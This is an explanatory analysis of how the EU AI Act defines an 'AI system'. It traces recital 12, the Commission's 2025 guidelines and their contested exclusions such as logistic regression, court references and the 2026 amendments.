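Much of the recital comes from Parliament, including the aim of aligning with international organisations and the contrast with "simpler" software. The Council contributed the exclusion of systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The recital's central statement, that a "key characteristic of AI systems is their capability to infer", is new. The European Commission's *Recital 12* page prints the recital in full.

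The recital explains inference in two parts, joined by "and": the process of obtaining outputs, and a capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. These resemble the two meanings in the OECD memorandum. The negotiators may well have seen a draft of the memorandum, since *OECD's Revised AI Definition* was already quoting from one in 2023.

It is unclear whether a system needs both. If it does, an expert system with a hand-written knowledge base may not qualify, because it did not derive its model from anything. Yet the next sentence of the recital counts such systems as AI. If one part is enough, the payroll program qualifies, because it obtains outputs. It is excluded only by a later sentence, under which inference "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Those three terms are no more precise here than in Parliament's drafts.

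Two of the three categories on the 2021 technique list also appear in the recital. The techniques that enable inference "include" machine learning, which learns from data how to achieve objectives, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which work from encoded knowledge. The 2021 definition required a system to use a listed technique, but the final one does not. The recital mentions these techniques to explain what inference is, and the word "include" leaves room for others.

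The final text does not list statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, or search and optimisation. The drafters also left out the recital passages in which the Council and Parliament had each dealt with such methods. A logistic regression fitted to past loans still matches the final recital's description of machine learning, so a lender could be wrong to read the omission as exempting its old formula.

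By contrast, the recital points towards excluding a hand-made scorecard, because people alone define its rules. For example, a bank's credit officers might decide from experience to give ten points for a steady job and five for owning a home. The same reasoning applies even if a fitted formula would have produced the same points, because the distinction depends on how the bank made the scorecard, which an applicant who is refused a loan would not notice.

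The word "solely" also affects the workaround that Renda and Engler had described, in which a programmer copies a trained model into if-then code. The programmer types the rules, but the rules come from a machine-learning model, so it is hard to say that natural persons alone defined them.

Logic-based systems remain the hardest to classify. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's commentary, finds the recital contradictory on whether the definition covers human-written rules. The Council's 2022 recitals had the same problem with expert systems. The OECD's example of an implicit objective, the instruction to stop at a red light, is also a human-written rule.

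The OECD's discussion of Deep Blue, the chess computer, suggests one way to resolve the contradiction. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, which determine the legal moves, but its good moves came largely from reasoning about how the game might continue. On this view, software is AI when its results depend on reasoning that goes beyond what its programmers wrote down. That would exclude a benefits calculator and might include a tax-advice system that combines hundreds of legal rules, but the recital sets no threshold for how much reasoning is enough.

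Until 2023, commentary on the Act usually used "Annex I" to mean the 2021 list of techniques. In the final Act, Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, which help to determine which AI systems are high-risk, but not what counts as an AI system. These laws were still in Annex II in the Council of the EU's table of November 2023, before the annexes were renumbered.

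The final Act gives the Commission no power to amend Article 3(1), which removes the objection that Austria and others raised in 2021. Instead, it provides for Commission guidelines on applying the definition. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

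## Which systems the definition covers in practice, 2025–2026

Article 3(1) began to apply on 2 February 2025, together with the Act's bans on certain practices. The Commission published its guidelines on the definition four days later and formally adopted them on 29 July 2025 as document C(2025) 5053.

### Seven elements

The European Commission divides the definition into seven elements. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of whether ordinary software, such as a payroll program, would meet each one.

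| Element | The Commission's reading | Does ordinary software pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | any computing hardware and software, including quantum and even biological computers | yes |
| Autonomy | required, but "some reasonable degree" of independence is enough | nearly always |
| Adaptiveness | optional | does not matter |
| Objectives | stated goals, or goals that one can deduce from the system's behaviour | yes |
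| Inference | required; the system works out how to generate outputs, using AI techniques | usually not |
| Outputs | predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | often |
| Influence on an environment | an active effect on physical objects or digital spaces | nearly always |

The autonomy requirement is easy to meet because the Commission rules out only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs someone to type in the data still meets it if the program then produces the result by itself. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026), a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, concludes that autonomy in this sense is close to automation and cannot distinguish AI from other software. It cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who had already identified inference as the decisive feature in his comments on the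 negotiators' final text.

The Commission reads inference broadly. It distinguishes a "building" phase before deployment from a "use" phase after it, and a system need not show every element of the definition in both phases. The words "infers how to generate outputs" refer to the building phase, when a developer uses machine learning or encoded knowledge to produce the system. This reading also helps counter Renda and Engler's workaround, in which a developer copies a trained model into if-then code to avoid the definition.

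### What the Commission excludes

In the guidelines' most contested passage, which begins at paragraph 40, the Commission accepts that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but excludes them from the definition because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. It describes four categories of these systems.

| Category | Examples | Reason for exclusion |
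|---|---|---|
| Improving mathematical optimisation | a learned model that speeds up a weather simulation by approximating cloud physics; a satellite network that predicts traffic to allocate bandwidth | they improve computing performance and do not go beyond "basic data processing" |
| Basic data processing | a database search for last month's buyers of a product; an ordinary spreadsheet; a sales dashboard; statistical checks on poll data | they follow fixed human instructions or only describe data |
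| Classical heuristics | a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions with a preset formula | they apply predefined rules and do not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average; predicting a share price as its historical mean | a basic statistical rule can match their performance |

Basic data processing is the easiest exclusion to defend, since recital 12 already leaves out systems whose rules people alone define. For the other exclusions, the Commission relied partly on tests that appear in neither Article 3(1) nor the recital, including age and performance. Under the age test, a system's use in a "consolidated manner for many years" may indicate that it does only basic data processing.

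The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised both tests the day after publication. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls the reasoning about age "bizarre" and says that how long a system has been in use should be irrelevant. This seems right. Decision trees date from the 1980s, and a test of age would exempt more machine learning from the law every year. The performance test is odd too, because taken literally it would exclude a neural network that forecasts no better than a simple average until its developer improved it.

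A broader complaint is that excluding systems by method brings back the kind of technique test that Parliament had removed. In 2021 software could be an AI system only if it used a listed method, and now using certain methods may exclude it. *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) argues that no natural line separates the excluded methods from the covered ones. A single neuron in a neural network multiplies, adds and normalises numbers, and a linear regression also computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The Commission could answer that it looks at how developers build a system, not only at the arithmetic. That would distinguish both methods from hand-written rules but not from each other, because developers fit both to data.

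The Commission's guidelines separate expert systems from hand-written rules no more clearly than recital 12 did. In paragraph 39 the Commission counts as AI systems that draw conclusions from rules and facts encoded by human experts, and it accepts "sorting, searching, matching, chaining" as ways of doing so. In paragraph 46 it excludes database software that sorts or filters. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that works by search. Paragraph 39 gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, but paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Data Protection Report finds that the recital's contradictions about human-written rules have been "replicated and magnified".

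The Commission's best defence is that it never meant the categories as a checklist. It warns against applying the definition "mechanically", rules out exhaustive lists, and asks for an assessment of each system's own architecture and functions. This leaves room to correct a bad result in a particular case, but gives little help to a company that wants to know in advance whether the Act covers its product. The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* describes an alternative the institute proposed during the Commission's consultation, which would judge systems on three factors, including the amount of data or specialist knowledge used in development. This approach avoids naming methods, but someone would still have to decide how much data or knowledge is enough.

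The Commission also points out that the "vast majority" of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. Scalzo and others had used the same argument to defend the 2021 definition. The argument is fair for a weather model but not for lenders' software, which is in a high-risk area if it counts as AI.

### The dispute over logistic regression

Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that accelerate and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". On the day of publication, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression.

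ICCL disagrees, arguing that the exclusion covers regression only when it is used to make another computation more efficient. It relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that improve computing performance with adjustments to a system's "decision making models". Software that assesses people for benefits or loans would involve adjustments to decision-making models, so on this reading it would stay within the Act.

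The grammar of the first sentence supports ICCL's reading, since regression appears there as an example of what the excluded systems speed up. But the Commission then says that "those models" can infer without going beyond basic data processing, which makes more sense if the models are the regressions themselves. As both ICCL and Poretschkin point out, that explanation also conflicts with recital 12, under which the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin adds that fitting a regression is itself an optimisation, as is training most machine-learning models, and that speeding up optimisation generally has nothing to do with either.

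During the Commission's consultation, industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether logistic regression was AI. Poretschkin, citing a November 2025 European Central Bank newsletter, writes that practitioners and regulators were still uncertain after the guidelines came out.

The Fraunhofer paper is the most careful attempt to locate the boundary. It grades systems by how far data, as opposed to people, determine the route from input to output:

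- **Level 0:** people fix the whole route, as in hand-coded rules.
- **Level 1:** people fix the form of the calculation and data set the numbers in it.
- **Level 2:** data also select among options that people listed, such as which variables to use.
- **Level 3:** data build the structure itself, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree.
- **Level 4:** data also shape the features that the system works with, as in deep neural networks and large language models.

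A plain logistic regression is at Level 1. It estimates the probability of default as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x stands for the applicant's characteristics, w for the weight on each and b for a constant. The developer chooses this formula in advance, and the records of past borrowers determine only w and b.

Real credit scores involve more than the formula, because lenders first sort each characteristic into brackets, such as income bands, and choose which characteristics to include. To see how much this matters, Poretschkin built two logistic regression scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For one, a decision-tree algorithm set the brackets and an automated procedure picked the characteristics. For the other, the researchers did both by hand, using summary statistics.

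The automated and manual scorecards performed almost identically. They scored 0.8517 and 0.8502, respectively, on a standard measure of the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter. A borrower with one payment 30 to 59 days late lost 13 points on the automated scorecard and 14 on the manual one. Yet Poretschkin places the automated scorecard at Level 3, where a system clearly can infer, and the manual one at Level 1, where the guidelines do not settle whether it can.

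An applicant would hardly notice the difference between the two systems, but the lender might have high-risk duties for only one of them. A system could also move from one category to the other. Poretschkin considers that a system can still infer if staff merge two similar income bands that the algorithm produced, but loses that capability if they discard the bands and set their own. This is because the definition looks at how developers build a system, which is an awkward test for a law about the effects of automated decisions on people.

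### Three systems under three texts

The table compares how three systems would fare under the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the final Act as the Commission reads it.

| System | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act with the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits calculator with hand-coded rules | disputed | probably outside | outside, unless it works like an expert system |
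| Credit score built with logistic regression | inside | probably inside | disputed |
| Chatbot based on a large language model | inside | inside | inside |

**The benefits calculator** applies the ministry's rules to a family's size and income to work out a payment. Whether it counted as an AI system depended in 2021 on how broadly one read "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", and in 2023 on Parliament's recital about "simpler software systems".

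The final text is clearer, since recital 12 and paragraph 46 both exclude fixed rules written by people. But the ministry could instead encode the same legislation as a knowledge base and use an inference engine to work out which of several hundred provisions apply to a claimant. Under paragraph 39, that software would probably count as an AI system, even if every family received the same payment as before. This matters because the Act lists assessing eligibility for essential public benefits as a high-risk use.

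**The credit score** was clearly covered in 2021, but its status is now unclear. The 2021 list named statistical approaches, and Parliament's recitals probably covered the score as machine learning. Under the final text, the answer depends on how one reads paragraph 42 and, according to Poretschkin's analysis, on whether a person or an algorithm chose the brackets. A lender that let an algorithm choose them would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

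**The chatbot** met the definition throughout, although before Parliament accepted implicit objectives, a developer might have argued that it fell outside because nobody had defined all of its goals. The European Commission gives language models that learn to predict the next piece of text as an example of machine learning, and mentions GPT models as generating content.

### Where things stand in late 2026

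Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1). Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrows the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and adds definitions of small and medium-sized companies. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The legislators narrowed "safety component" because they thought the old wording risked making too many AI systems high-risk. Their concern resembles earlier complaints about the definition of AI, but they addressed it through the high-risk rules.

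The legislators did, however, put a list of techniques back into the Act. A new Annex XIV sorts AI systems into types so that authorities can specify which ones an independent assessment body may check. The types include machine learning, generative AI, and a group that covers symbolic AI, expert systems and "search and optimisation". The list classifies only programs that already count as AI systems under the Act. Still, it shows that the legislators regard some search-based systems as AI, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's exclusion of the chess program. The Commission can amend Annex XIV by delegated act, but Austria's 2021 objection does not apply here because the annex leaves the scope of the law unchanged.

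The amendments also make the dispute over credit scoring less urgent. The high-risk requirements for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The guidelines still give the old date in a footnote.

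The Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines on the definition since July 2025. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), it promised to update them in light of practical experience. Its 2026 draft guidelines cover high-risk classification and transparency duties, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The definition guidelines are not binding, but they may affect fines because the Act requires member states to take Commission guidelines into account in their rules on penalties.

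The Court of Justice is not known to have ruled on Article 3(1). In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote that, to his knowledge, two references from the Sofia District Court were the first cases before any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. In the older one, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer challenged its automatic calculation of fees. The 17 questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) concern consumer law and Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions involving high-risk AI systems. None of them is about whether the billing software is an AI system. Software that only applies a tariff probably is not one. In December 2025, the Court dismissed a later request involving the same parties as manifestly inadmissible because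 it lacked sufficient information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

The other reference may come closer to the definition. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, describes a dispute between two insurers in which an expert used software to prepare a court report. The software apparently simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Bulgarian judges ask whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can be a high-risk AI system. Generating automated outcomes is not the same as using elements of AI, and a simulation that only applies equations its programmers wrote may not be an AI system. The Court could say so, answer only on the high-risk category,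 or refuse the request.

Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November in a better-known case about Google's Gemini chatbot, but that case concerns copyright (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

### The OECD wording in other laws

One aim of adopting the OECD's wording was to match the law elsewhere, and this has partly worked. Article 2 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, follows the OECD's 2023 definition almost word for word. Both definitions put autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence.

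The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 uses the core of the OECD's 2019 definition, including the phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD and the EU have since dropped. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI adopted the same definition. Even where the wording matches, the Commission's exclusions apply only to the EU's AI Act, so a treaty party or an American agency could treat a logistic regression as AI while a European regulator did not.
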